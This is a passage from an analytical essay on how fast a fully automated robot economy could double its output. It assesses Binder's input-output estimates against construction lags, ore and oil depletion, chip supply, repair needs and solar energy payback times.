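| Remove what only human workers need | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| Also manage plants better, build cheaper equipment and use more labour | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
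| Remove what only human workers need, and use old recipes for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| Use old recipes wherever a comparison is possible, with better management and cheaper equipment too | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

Binder is most confident about the savings from removing what exists only for people. A mine staffed by robots needs no canteen, payroll department or head office, and its lorries need no cabs. Offices account for the largest savings. Some of the amounts are guesses, such as the share of legal and accounting work that exists only because companies employ people, but it seems hard to dispute that there would be a saving.

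Better management contributes little. Half of the assumed gain consists of using less labour, which robots have already made cheap.

Cheaper and less durable equipment could contribute more, raising the rate from 0.68 to almost 0.85 on its own. An economy that doubles every year grows about a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine built to last that long would provide almost all of its service when it was a negligible part of the total. Owners would do better with a cheaper machine that wore out sooner. But the limits on how much cheaper each kind of equipment can be made are engineering estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and are not based on measurements. Binder thinks the total is more reliable than the individual entries, because foundations, power lines and aircraft leave little room for change.

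The estimate for using more labour is even less certain. Robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8 percent of today's wage, so industries would use more labour and fewer specialised machines. Economists have measured how companies respond to small changes in wages, and Binder extrapolates from those measurements to a fall of more than 90 percent. In his solution, half of all industries cut the equipment they need per unit of output by more than half. He warns against taking the numbers too seriously.

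The old production methods are better evidence because factories actually used them. The von Neumann rate of the American economy, calculated with free labour, has more than halved since 1947. Over that period, companies replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but required more equipment per tonne of steel. Binder lets robots use the methods of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017, and a computer program picks whichever allows the fastest growth.

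He finds only 97 of the 398 industries comparable enough to include. For the best of these he compares physical amounts, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours, but for many others, mostly in machinery, he has to use sales adjusted for inflation. Even comparisons by the tonne may mislead, since steel from a 1947 mill might not be good enough for a 2017 motor. The rule that an industry must adopt everything from its chosen year biases the estimate in the opposite direction. For example, an aluminium smelter that uses 1972 methods must also use construction and legal services as it did in 1972.

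Binder's range of four to eight months is reasonable if most of these changes work. The better-supported changes are removing what people need and using old recipes for the most comparable goods, and together they bring the doubling time down to about seven months. Getting to four or five months also requires the weaker estimates.

### Dollars, industries and hidden shortages

The tables record dollars, while growth depends on physical quantities such as lathes and tonnes of steel. The calculated growth rate is the same either way as long as each industry makes a single product. Suppose that in the two-good economy a machine costs $100,000 and a robot $30,000. Converting from physical units to dollars of equipment per dollar of yearly output lowers the figure for robots needed to make machines from 0.5 to 0.15 and raises the figure for machines needed to make robots from 0.3 to 1.0. The other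 two entries stay the same. The largest eigenvalue is still 1.144, because prices only change the units in which each good is measured.

The table treats each industry's products as interchangeable, so it doesn't distinguish a dollar of bottling lines from a dollar of machines for etching computer chips. If growth needs mainly the etching machines, and those take much more equipment to make than the average machine, the calculated rate is too high. djbinder accepted that figures for a larger industry could hide a shortage in chipmaking, but thought such a shortage unlikely to limit growth for long, since the economy could build more chip plants.

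Imports add a similar uncertainty. Binder treats the United States as a closed economy, so he counts a machine tool from Germany or Japan as if an American factory had made it with American methods. The lower German and Japanese rates in his OECD check, 0.39 and 0.50, suggest that this could make his American result slightly too high.

Measuring growth by GDP wouldn't avoid these problems. The economist Philip Trammell argues that self-replicating robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without one in GDP, or the reverse, because goods and their prices would change so much. Binder measures physical output, which is sounder for this purpose, but his result still depends on the 2017 prices he uses to add up different goods.

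### Tasks that resist automation

Whether automation is complete matters more than any of these details. The economists Jones and Tonetti model output as a combination of tasks that substitute poorly for one another, so a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. In US data, they find that machines have improved at the average task at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have, so automation speeds up growth by moving tasks from people to machines. But in their projections, growth accelerates remarkably slowly. Even after machines have taken over most tasks, total output is limited by the "weak links", the tasks that people still do.

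Binder's reply, that production could still grow twentyfold if people had to do one task in twenty, holds when tasks combine in strictly fixed proportions, like wheels and frames in bicycles. If some substitution is possible, the limit is higher. Suppose that people must still do a share f of all tasks, that they are equally good at each, and that machines do the rest in unlimited amounts. With an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, output can grow by a factor of

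(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

before labour stops it. An elasticity of 0 means fixed proportions.

| Share of tasks that still need people | Largest expansion, σ = 0 | Largest expansion, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times | 4 times |
| 20 percent | 5 times | 25 times |
| 5 percent | 20 times | 400 times |
| 1 percent | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Growth can therefore be rapid despite weak links, provided few of them remain. If people still had to do half of all tasks, output could double only once or twice before workers ran short. If they had to do 5 percent, it could double four to eight times. Jones and Tonetti get slow acceleration partly because automation arrives gradually in their model, while Binder starts with machines that can already do nearly everything. Evidence on how many tasks will remain hard to automate, and for how long, would do more to establish how fast output could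 grow than a better input-output table.

Binder also points out that many of the tasks hardest to automate have nothing to do with making machines. An economy can double its steel output while people still do all the childcare and legal work. This answers objections based on services well, but not those based on weak links inside industry. If only a few thousand technicians could repair the machines that make computer chips, the shortage could limit chip production even while millions of redundant drivers were looking for work.

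### What other growth models add

Economists who assume full automation have reached similar conclusions without input-output tables. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate, because machines could replicate themselves. Automating research would speed up this increase but might not cause it on its own. Part 1 also cites a 2001 growth model by the economist Robin Hanson as broadly in line with its own one-year doubling.

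The simplest growth model of this kind makes output proportional to capital, Y = AK. Capital then grows at the rate sA − d, where s is the share reinvested and d is the rate of wear. This is the same formula as for a stock of robots, with A in place of 1/P. The model doesn't supply a value for A, the yearly output from each dollar of capital. Davidson and Hadshar estimate A with a single ratio, and Binder estimates something similar with 398 industries. The growth models support the claim that full automation would speed up growth, but they are not separate evidence for a doubling time of one year.

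Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, consider whether AI could make growth about ten times faster. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, so it would instead grow by about 30 percent and double in two to three years. They weigh nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation. Binder's calculation can't answer those objections by itself, because an input-output table leaves out regulation and assumes that automation is already complete.

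Vasco Grilo (2026) makes a more general version of this criticism in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a post sharing an interview with Binder. He thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence about how likely it is. Binder partly agrees. He writes that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right, though he considers this a question about technology, not economics. That view is too narrow, because even if machines could do every task, their owners would still decide how much to consume and governments would still decide what to permit. An economy that reinvested only a fifth of its output would take more than four years to double.

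## Building time, mining and coordination

Binder's central doubling time of ten and a half months assumes that factories take no time to build and that every new machine starts work as soon as it is complete. In practice, capital goods spend months or years being built or shipped. The construction lag is the time from committing resources to a capital good until its first useful output.

Let K be the capital at work and a the value that each unit of it produces per year, which is one divided by the payback time. If new capital starts work d years after its owners pay for it, today's additions come from the output of d years ago. Ignoring wear,

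dK/dt = a·K(t − d)

If K grows steadily at the rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(gd) when the owners paid. Substituting this gives

g·e^(gd) = a

A spreadsheet can solve this by trial and error. The delay multiplies the effective cost of capital by e^(gd), so waiting for one doubling time has the same effect as doubling the price of the equipment.

| Delay | Payback of six weeks (a = 8.7) | Payback of five months (a = 2.4) | Payback of fifteen months (a = 0.8) |
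|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 weeks | 3.5 months | 10.4 months |
| 3 months | 2.3 months | 5.2 months | 12.3 months |
| 6 months | 3.3 months | 6.5 months | 14.0 months |
| 1 year | 5.0 months | 8.9 months | 17.0 months |
| 2 years | 7.9 months | 12.8 months | 22.1 months |

With a six-week payback, a six-month delay more than triples the doubling time, from four weeks to over three months. With a = 0.8, close to Binder's rate for the whole economy, a two-year delay only about doubles the doubling time, from 10 months to 22.

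The delay matters more when payback is short because the capital could have grown more in that time. Robots with a six-week payback and no delay would multiply 77-fold in six months, while capital with a = 0.8 would grow by only half. Once the delay is much longer than the payback time, shortening the payback further does little to speed growth. For the six-week robots with a six-month delay, halving the payback time cuts the doubling time from 3.3 months to 2.5, while halving the delay cuts it to 2.3. For capital with a = 0.8 and the same delay, halving the payback time cuts the doubling time from 14 months to 8.5, while halving the delay cuts it only to 12.3.

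### How long factories take to build

The delay in the formula is shorter than the time it takes to build a factory, because builders pay for materials as they go. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the effective lag at roughly half the construction time. In a six-month project, builders buy the first materials six months before the factory is finished and the last ones just before the end, so the effective lag is about three months.

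This holds well at moderate speeds. If owners spread their spending evenly over a building time of T years and nothing works until the end, the growth rate is

g = ln(1 + aT)/T

With a = 0.8 and two years of building, the doubling time is 17.4 months, almost the same as with a one-year delay. Early spending matters more when growth is very fast. With a six-week payback and six months of building, for example, the effective lag is about 57 percent of the building time.

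Binder gives buildings and equipment separate lags, since each makes up about half of the capital. With lags of six months for buildings and five weeks for equipment, growth falls from 0.79 a year to 0.66 in Part 1's table. Part 3 quotes 0.63 for the same lags and doesn't explain the difference. Part 3 starts from a rate of 0.68, which comes from giving each industry a separate lag. Rates of 0.63 to 0.68 mean doubling in 12 to 13 months. The longest lags in Part 1, two years for buildings and six months for equipment, reduce growth to 0.46, or a doubling every 18 months.

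Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory, which took 168 days to build, is the usual example of fast construction. Most factories take one to two years, and specialised equipment can take more than a year to arrive. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could put up industrial buildings in three to six months. The Shanghai plant shows this is possible for a car factory, but it is one exceptional project. Steelworks, refineries and chip plants also need long testing and adjustment before they produce at full rate. Part 3 allows for this in 19 industries, but assumes that AI and robots would cut the time to about a third and that permits would take no time.

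Part 3 also leaves out order backlogs. Buyers may wait years for a large power transformer, but Part 3 counts only the roughly three months it takes to make one. This is reasonable for an economy that has been growing fast for some time, because transformer makers would have expanded along with everyone else and waiting in a queue ties up little capital. It is too optimistic for the first few years, when power companies would still have to wait for transformers.

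### What it costs to build in a hurry

Davidson and Hadshar argue that doubling the robots in five months would mean building new factories in weeks, about 50 times faster than now, with "very large cost penalties". They don't estimate the penalties, and they overstate how much faster construction would have to be, because builders can have several generations of factories under way at once. If payback takes five months and each factory takes five months to build, the formula for even spending gives a doubling time of exactly five months. Building a factory in five months is two to five times as fast as ordinary construction, and the Shanghai plant came close to that.

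If the payback time stayed at five months, the robots could double in 7 to 9.5 months even if factories took one to two years to build. But the payback time would probably be longer, because owners in a fast-growing economy have to recover the cost of each factory sooner. Correcting for this raised the doubling time to about a year and a half when capital was half the robot's price, so it is a stronger objection to a five-month doubling than construction speed.

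The lag formula also gives the most that owners should pay for speed. Cutting the delay from d to a shorter time d′ is worthwhile if it raises the total cost of capital by less than a factor of

e^(g(d − d′))

where g is the growth rate with the longer delay. For a cut from one year to one month, the limit is 1.6 times the normal cost when a = 0.8, 2.4 times with a five-month payback and 4.6 times with a six-week payback. So if building in weeks tripled the cost, only owners with very short payback times would gain from it.

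Construction planners expect each additional week cut from a project to cost more than the last. They can save time only on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must be done in order, such as digging, pouring concrete, letting it harden and installing machines on it. Adding a crew to the slowest task is cheap at first. Later the crews get in each other's way, several tasks become critical at once, and the planners have to pay for idle cranes, spare parts and factory-made sections.

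Robots would remove some of these costs, since they don't need overtime pay or tire on a night shift, but they wouldn't make concrete harden faster. Robot builders could therefore probably reach Shanghai's pace at a modest extra cost. Davidson and Hadshar are probably right that building in weeks would carry very large penalties, though their own two-year doubling doesn't require any speed-up.

### Metals

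Fast growth also uses up good ore sooner. The conference paper *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) argues, in the context of energy, that the time until a resource runs out is inversely proportional to the growth rate of demand. An economy growing at 3 percent a year takes 77 years to become ten times larger, while one growing at Binder's central rate takes less than three years.

Miners generally take the richest ore first. When the metal content of the ore halves, they dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, which takes roughly twice as much equipment. The average copper ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900, compared with about 0.5 percent now. Part 1 estimates how much more mining capital each tonne of metal would need as the economy grew, assuming no improvement in technology and no switching between metals.

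| Metal | Economy 2 times larger | 5 times larger | 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

These increases barely affect growth. Binder estimates that realistic multipliers for all the metals together would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year, which adds roughly a week to the doubling time. Mining is only about 4 percent of the supply chain for investment, and a fast-growing economy needs far more iron than anything else. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much capital per tonne, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year.

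The estimate is less certain beyond a tenfold expansion, which at this pace is three years away. By then, copper ore would contain only about 0.15 percent copper. Below about 0.1 percent, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and its atoms are spread through ordinary rock. Extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper for most electrical uses. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and aluminium ore is plentiful.

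Dysprosium is harder to replace. It keeps the strongest permanent magnets working at high temperatures, which makes it useful in compact robot motors. It occurs mixed with other rare earths, so miners would have to extract 50 to 100 tonnes of material for each tonne of dysprosium. Ferrite magnets need no rare earths but store about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so the motors would be bulkier.

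Davidson and Hadshar expect this kind of substitution to prevent any serious shortage. They point out that resource limits have never capped economic growth, and that the human body is a capable machine made mostly of carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. The historical record is good evidence that substitutes exist, but weaker evidence of how quickly industry can adopt them, because past economies grew by a few percent a year and had decades to redesign their products.

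One reader of Part 1 raised the supply of gold and silver, which electronics makers use in small amounts. He calculated that extracting the world's current output of both metals from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. As he acknowledged, this is an extreme case, because miners would exhaust every remaining ore deposit first and rising prices would make users economise. Most gold goes into jewellery, bars and coins, so electronics makers could outbid those buyers for a long time. Silver is a more serious concern because industry uses much more of it. Binder's table can't show whether either metal would limit growth, because it groups both with iron and stops at a twentyfold increase in capital.

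The time needed to open a mine could matter more than the quality of the ore. A new mine today can take more than a decade to open, including exploration, permits and financing. In the lag formula, a delay of just under five years multiplies the effective cost of capital by 20 when growth is 0.64 a year. According to Part 1, a twentyfold increase for iron, gold, silver and other minor ores would slow growth to that rate, and doubling would take 13 months instead of ten and a half.

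This is the cost if the owners pay for the whole mine at the start. Exploration and permits take much of the time but little of the money, so a well-established robot economy could begin those stages early and lose much less. The first years would be harder. Miners could expand existing pits and run them day and night, but extra spending this year won't produce ore next year from a mine nobody has started.

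### Oil

Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, but people burn most of the oil they extract. According to Part 1, the world has used about half of its 3,100 billion barrels of recoverable oil. Roughly 500 billion of the barrels used went into building the capital that exists today. Doubling the economy would take another 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned in the process. Making it five times larger would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, but only about 1,500 billion remain.

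The reader who raised gold and silver thought this too pessimistic. Some of the capital that the oil helped build no longer exists, smelters and power stations rely more on other fuels, and commercial plants already turn coal and gas into liquid fuel. Binder replied that his limit applies only to current production methods and that there are plenty of substitutes. The question is how much capital the substitutes need.

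If oil and gas took five times as much capital to extract, growth would fall to 0.58, or a doubling every 14 months. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder therefore expects a switch to electricity from other sources. At the costs forecast for 2030, he calculates a growth rate of 0.50 with nuclear power, or a doubling every 17 months. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, the rate is 0.45, or a doubling every 18 months, though he accepts that four hours isn't enough for a reliable supply. Both doubling times exclude any construction lag.

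He is more optimistic in his summary figure. He doubles the capital needed for mining and fossil fuels, which lowers growth to 0.70. Adding lags of six months for buildings and one month for equipment lowers it to 0.59, a doubling time of 14 months. But he intends the extra capital to cover the cost of replacing fossil fuels, and his results for nuclear and solar power are much lower than 0.70. Applying a similar lag to those results gives growth of about 0.40 to 0.44, or a doubling every 19 to 21 months. With today's technology, the doubling time in a long expansion would probably be closer to that range than to 14 months, although the first doubling could run largely on fossil fuels.

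### Parts, transport and repair

A factory with enough machines, metal and power can still stand idle if one part is missing. Somebody has to plan what to make, match thousands of parts, keep stocks, move goods, test them and repair whatever breaks.

The matching problem grows with the number of parts. If a robot has 2,000 different parts, and each is in stock 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, all of them will be in stock together only about 14 percent of the time. Raising the figure for each part to 99.999 percent makes the full set available 98 percent of the time, but it requires larger stocks. A motor in storage is capital that is not yet in use, so holding it slows growth in the same way as a construction lag.

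Binder expects savings from removing what only people need, which includes much of today's administration, and AI could cheaply make the remaining decisions. But better planning can't remove the time goods spend in transit or testing.

Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines a solar power system designed for very fast reproduction, in which materials spend only about two days, on average, between processing and first use. A few days of loading, storage and transport at each step would take longer than the processing itself, and materials pass through two or three such steps. Binder expects AI and neighbouring factories to keep most of these delays under a day, but he has no measurements of a supply chain that works that way.

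He also says that robots, vehicles and chips have much longer supply chains, which may limit growth more tightly. If everything passed through 12 steps and lost ten days at each, the total delay would be four months. By the lag formula, this would raise the doubling time from 4 weeks to nearly 12 with a six-week payback, and from 10.4 months to 12.9 with a = 0.8. Long supply chains are therefore a serious objection to doubling in weeks, but a minor one to doubling in a year.

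Repairs are harder to estimate. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems and robots could keep themselves going without people. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives the example of a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If each repair also took a week, the robot would work half the time and its payback time would double, even without counting the cost of the repairs.

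Lee adds that much of the remaining human work is scattered. Someone has to climb a telephone pole, crawl under a building to connect a cable, or be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine fails. A robot that does 99 percent of the job still needs a person nearby for the rest. He concludes that a modern economy would need far more than a few thousand people to fill such gaps, possibly tens of millions. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn these tasks together, much as language models learned many kinds of office work at once. They disagree mainly about when full automation will arrive. If robots can already do every repair, the only remaining costs are spare parts and idle time.

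Even Lee's timetable implies quick doubling. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a robot with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable ones. Growing from 10,000 robots to 100 million in that time would mean doubling every 9 to 18 months. But growth from such a small base is easier, because the robots would need only a small share of the world's metal and factory space.

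### Would chip production set the pace?

If robot factories can double every four months but their motor suppliers can double only once a year, robot production will soon double only once a year too. The robot makers could redesign the robot to use a different motor, or pay the suppliers to expand. Paying them works when they lack capital, but less well when they lack knowledge or when the next step in expanding takes time. Computer chips are the most disputed case because chipmakers may face all three limits.

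In the comments under Part 1, one reader said he had long thought that cutting-edge chip production would be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year, though he didn't expect it to prevent fast growth altogether. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital an economy needs, even on pessimistic cost assumptions, and that extra production can make up for long lead times. The reader doubted that money alone could expand such a complex industry so quickly, and suggested that the limit might appear only after the fourth doubling, when the economy would need 16 times as many chips.

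The lag formula supports Binder for an economy that is already growing steadily. At a growth rate of 0.6 a year, a three-year delay makes chip plants about six times as expensive in effect. That should slow growth less than making all robots and computing ten times as expensive. Binder tested that case and still found a doubling in 18 months. But the formula assumes that three years earlier someone ordered enough plants to match the growth that followed.

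An economy starting from today's industry would not have those plants. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes how the waits lengthen as AI companies buy more computing power. Renting a few chips takes almost no time. Buying tens of thousands involves long negotiations and delivery times, and building new data centres and chip plants takes several years. More money could shorten some of these waits, but plants that nobody has begun to build would still take time to build.

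Knowledge may be a tighter limit than money. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. If she is right, AI could copy the expertise to every new plant at once, and a lack of expertise would no longer limit how many plants could open.

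A third commenter suggested that the shortage might affect only the most advanced chips. These depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing very fine circuits with machines that are hard to make in large numbers. Factories could more easily expand production of older chips, which are good enough for motor controllers and sensors. The AI that directs the robots would run less efficiently on older chips, so each robot would need more of them and more electricity. Whether the robots could still double every year would then depend on how much computation each one needs, which is one of the least certain estimates in Binder's calculation.

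## How long solar panels take to repay the energy used to make them

A solar panel takes a lot of energy to make and almost none to run. Its energy payback time is the time it takes to deliver as much energy as its makers used:

energy payback time = energy used to make and install it / energy it delivers per year

Manufacturers purify silicon, cut it into wafers, turn the wafers into cells and seal the cells behind glass in an aluminium frame. Installers add supports, cables and an inverter, which converts the panels' output to the alternating current that most equipment uses. The table gives invented round numbers for one kilowatt of panels.

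| Stage | Energy used |
|---|---|
| Purifying silicon | 500 kWh |
| Growing crystals and cutting wafers | 250 kWh |
| Making cells | 200 kWh |
| Glass, frame and module assembly | 350 kWh |
| Supports, cables and inverter | 150 kWh |
| Transport and installation | 50 kWh |
| Total | 1,500 kWh |

At a sunny site where the panels deliver 1,500 kWh a year, they take one year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. At a cloudier site where they deliver 1,000 kWh a year, they take 18 months.

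Real panels give similar results. Fraunhofer ISE (2021), a German solar research institute, put the payback time for rooftop systems in Europe at 13 to 15 months, using silicon panels made in China that convert 19.9 percent of sunlight into electricity. For the same kind of panel, the institute's figures ranged from 0.44 years in India to 1.42 years in Canada, according to pv magazine India's *India offers fastest energy payback on silicon solar rooftop systems* (2021). Large ground-mounted silicon systems now take about a year, according to Part 4 of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

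Sunlight can't explain the whole range, because India isn't three times as sunny as the inhabited parts of Canada. Much of the rest probably comes from the units. According to pv Europe's *Fraunhofer ISE PV report facts about solar energy worldwide*, the institute converts electricity into primary energy, meaning the fuel or other raw energy the grid would need to generate it.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 1,500 kWh in the example were electricity and 500 were heat from fuel. If the factory's grid turns 40 percent of its fuel energy into electricity, making the panels took 3,000 kWh of primary energy. On a grid that is 30 percent efficient, the panels' yearly output saves 5,000 kWh of primary energy, so the payback time is 0.6 years. On a mostly hydroelectric grid that is 80 percent efficient, the same panels in the same sunshine save only 1,875 kWh a year, so the payback time is 1.6 years.

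India's payback time of 0.44 years is too short for a robot factory running on its own panels, because the factory has no inefficient grid to replace. Its payback time depends on how much electricity the panels deliver compared with how much it takes to make more of them. About one year is a better starting estimate.

### From energy payback to doubling time

Some writers take a payback time of about a year as a sign that energy supply could grow quickly, and others take it as a limit on how fast it could grow. Shulman's forecast fits the first view. He expected energy supply to reach a doubling time of one month after solar technology improved roughly tenfold. That implies a doubling time of about ten months before the improvement, close to the payback time of today's panels.

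A reader who commented on Davidson and Hadshar's note reasoned that a factory running on its own solar panels can't copy itself until those panels have supplied the energy to make a second set. The commenter cited a review that found payback times of one to four years for different solar technologies, and concluded that copying must take at least a year. The minimum for wind power would be about half a year, based on a study of a turbine in north-eastern Brazil.

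The limit follows from the robot payback formula, using energy instead of money. If P is the energy payback time and f is the share of the energy used to make more panels, the panels grow at the rate f/P and double in 0.69P/f.

| Energy payback time | Doubling time with all energy going into panels | With half |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.2 months | 8.3 months |
| 1 year | 8.3 months | 17 months |
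| 15 months | 10 months | 21 months |
| 4 years | 2.8 years | 5.5 years |

The commenter's minimum of one year is therefore slightly too long, because each new panel starts contributing before the full set is finished. More importantly, the formula gives only an upper limit on growth. A long payback time rules out fast growth on the panels' own energy, but a short one doesn't guarantee it, because making panels also takes factories, machines and materials. Today's payback times are good evidence that energy alone wouldn't prevent yearly doubling, but they don't show that the rest of industry could grow that fast.

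By the same formula, the share of their output that panels use to make more panels is their growth rate times their payback time. Researchers who study how fast low-carbon energy can expand call this energy cannibalism. Panels with a one-year payback that double every year use 69 percent of their output to make more panels, leaving 31 percent for everything else. If they double every two years, roughly the historical pace that Davidson and Hadshar report for solar, they use 35 percent. With a four-year payback, the same pace would take 139 percent of their output, so the industry would consume more energy than it supplied as long as it grew that fast.

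### Energy for batteries, factories and robots

If half the energy goes into making panels, the other half has to supply everything else the economy makes and runs. The commenter listed batteries first, because aluminium smelters and chip plants can't tolerate long shutdowns when the sun isn't shining. Including batteries and the energy used to build the factory itself, the commenter estimated that a solar- or wind-powered factory would take years to copy itself, but gave no calculation.

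The factories' share can be estimated. Let τ be the time a factory must run before the energy that has gone into its products equals the energy that went into building it. In a stock growing at the rate g, the average factory is only 1/g years old, so there is little output over which to spread its energy cost. The effective payback time becomes

P(1 + τg)

Using the 2017 input-output tables, Binder estimates τ at 38 days for aluminium production and 235 days for semiconductors. If the whole solar supply chain resembled aluminium production, panels with a one-year payback could double in 9.1 months instead of 8.3. If it resembled semiconductor production, they would take a year. The energy needed for factories therefore slows doubling noticeably, but isn't enough on its own to make it take several years.

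Robots add to the demand. In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that a robot draws about one kilowatt and a server with eight AI chips about twelve. If one server provides enough computing to replace 130 workers and one robot body replaces four, each robot needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server, or 12,000 kWh a year. With a one-year payback, making the panels to supply that power takes another 12,000 kWh, not counting the energy used to make the robot or any batteries.

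### Power from outside

The bound applies only when solar panels have to supply the energy for their own expansion. Panel makers can now draw on existing coal, gas, hydroelectric and nuclear plants, and in the early years this supply could matter more than the payback time.

The world uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts. If a tenth of this, 1.8 terawatts, went into making panels with a one-year energy payback, each year's production would add another 1.8 terawatts of average output, ignoring losses in converting fuel to electricity. Starting with no panels, their output would match the world's present supply after ten years if none of the new energy went into making more panels, and after about 2.4 years if all of it did.

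Energy from the old power stations matters less as the panels multiply. Once the panels supply several times as much, growth settles close to the rate the energy payback time allows. Fossil fuels could sustain a fast expansion for a few doublings, though oil would run short first and the emissions would be enormous.

### Panels designed to reproduce quickly

Payback times can also fall, because sunnier sites raise yearly output, and thinner cells and more efficient factories reduce the energy needed to make the panels. Another commenter replied that no law of physics requires the one-year limit, since some plants that live on sunlight double within days.

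In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder tests how far this could go. Ordinary panels contain heavy glass and metal to survive outdoors for 25 years, but in an economy that doubles every few months, panels that last a year would be enough. His design is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which machines roll out and staple to the ground. It absorbs light in two layers of perovskite (a class of crystalline materials), each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

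Making a square metre of this film takes about 4.1 megajoules. At a site where sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night, a square metre of film with 25 percent efficiency and a further 20 percent loss delivers 40 watts, or 3.5 megajoules a day. It therefore generates the energy used to make it in 1.2 days. Cables, power converters and batteries lengthen the payback time, as the table shows for grids that use the power on site or send it 1,000 kilometres.

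| Design | Energy payback | Doubling time from payback alone | Including factories | Including factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On site, no storage | 1.7 days | 1.2 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| On site, with storage | 4.3 days | 3.0 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 8.5 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 7.2 days | 13 days | 16 days |

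Storage shortens the payback time of the long-distance grid because a line carrying steady power needs less metal than one built for the midday peak. The energy used to build the factories matters much more here than for ordinary panels, because a factory that would normally have years to recover that energy has only a few days or weeks. Binder calculates that, with factories as energy-intensive as today's, the long-distance design with storage would double in 32 days instead of 13, not counting construction and transport delays.

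The design depends on several things that nobody has done at scale. The best laboratory cells of this type reach 28 percent efficiency, and Binder expects complete panels to reach 22 to 25 percent. His calculation uses the top of that range. The iron-air batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, but researchers have demonstrated it only for hundreds of hours. Claude estimated each factory's weight and construction time. The perovskite also contains caesium, and building enough panels for a world that used 100 terawatts would take more caesium than all known reserves, though Binder thinks other recipes could avoid it. A payback time of weeks seems plausible for a mature technology of this kind, but nothing now on sale comes close to it.

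Even with free energy, the whole economy would not double in weeks using current machinery. Binder's input-output model, when it assumes that plants run around the clock and leaves out equipment that only people need, gives a growth rate of 1.15 a year. Removing all energy costs raises that to about 1.5, which shortens the doubling time from seven months to five and a half. Industries such as machine tools and steel then limit growth.

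### An economy that runs on electricity

Input-output tables can also show how replacing fossil fuels with today's kinds of power plant would affect the whole economy. In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder replaces every three units of fossil energy that industry uses directly with one unit of electricity, since electric motors waste less energy than engines. This raises total electricity demand by 42 percent. He then assumes that a single technology supplies the whole grid, at costs projected by the American government. His growth rates give these doubling times, assuming that plants run around the clock and there is no construction lag.

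| Power source | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, no storage | 14 months | 12 months | 11 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 22 months | 18 months | 17 months |
| Wind, no storage | 15 months | 13 months | 12 months |
| Nuclear | 17 months | 17 months | 16 months |

With fossil fuels and no depletion, the same economy doubles in ten and a half months. In his article, Binder sums up the electrified case as doubling "closer to two years than one" at today's production costs, which fits the result for solar power with batteries at 2023 costs.

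In Part 4, solar electricity generation has a payback time of 1.57 years, compared with about a month for today's mix of power stations, which take much less energy to build but need fuel for as long as they run. The solar payback time alone would allow doubling in 13 months, but the requirements of other industries lengthen that to 17. This is slower than the 11 to 14 months in Part 1 for solar without storage, even though Part 4 leaves out the offices and other equipment that only people need. Binder doesn't explain the difference.

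The batteries are the weakest part of the estimate. As a reader of Part 1 pointed out, four hours of storage is too little for a reliable supply. At 2030 costs, the first four hours add about six months to the doubling time. If every further four hours added the same, twelve hours of storage would raise the doubling time to 31 months. Several cloudy days in a row would require even more storage.

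A real grid would probably need less storage than that, because wind often blows at night and some factories could run mainly in daylight. Those factories' machines would take longer to repay their cost, though, because they would stand idle for part of the day. Nuclear plants would avoid most of the storage problem, but they take years to build, and the 17 months in the table doesn't include construction time.

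## How fast organisms multiply and what that shows about machines

Some organisms copy themselves in days or hours. A fruit fly egg takes little more than a week to become a flying insect with eyes, muscles and a brain of over 100,000 neurons. Flies obey the same physics as machines, so the laws of physics don't require a complicated working object to take years to build another. If robot factories could never double in a month, the reason would have to be something that the factories need and flies don't.

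Several factors affect the comparison between organisms and robots, and they matter more for some organisms than for others. The result therefore depends on which organism is chosen.

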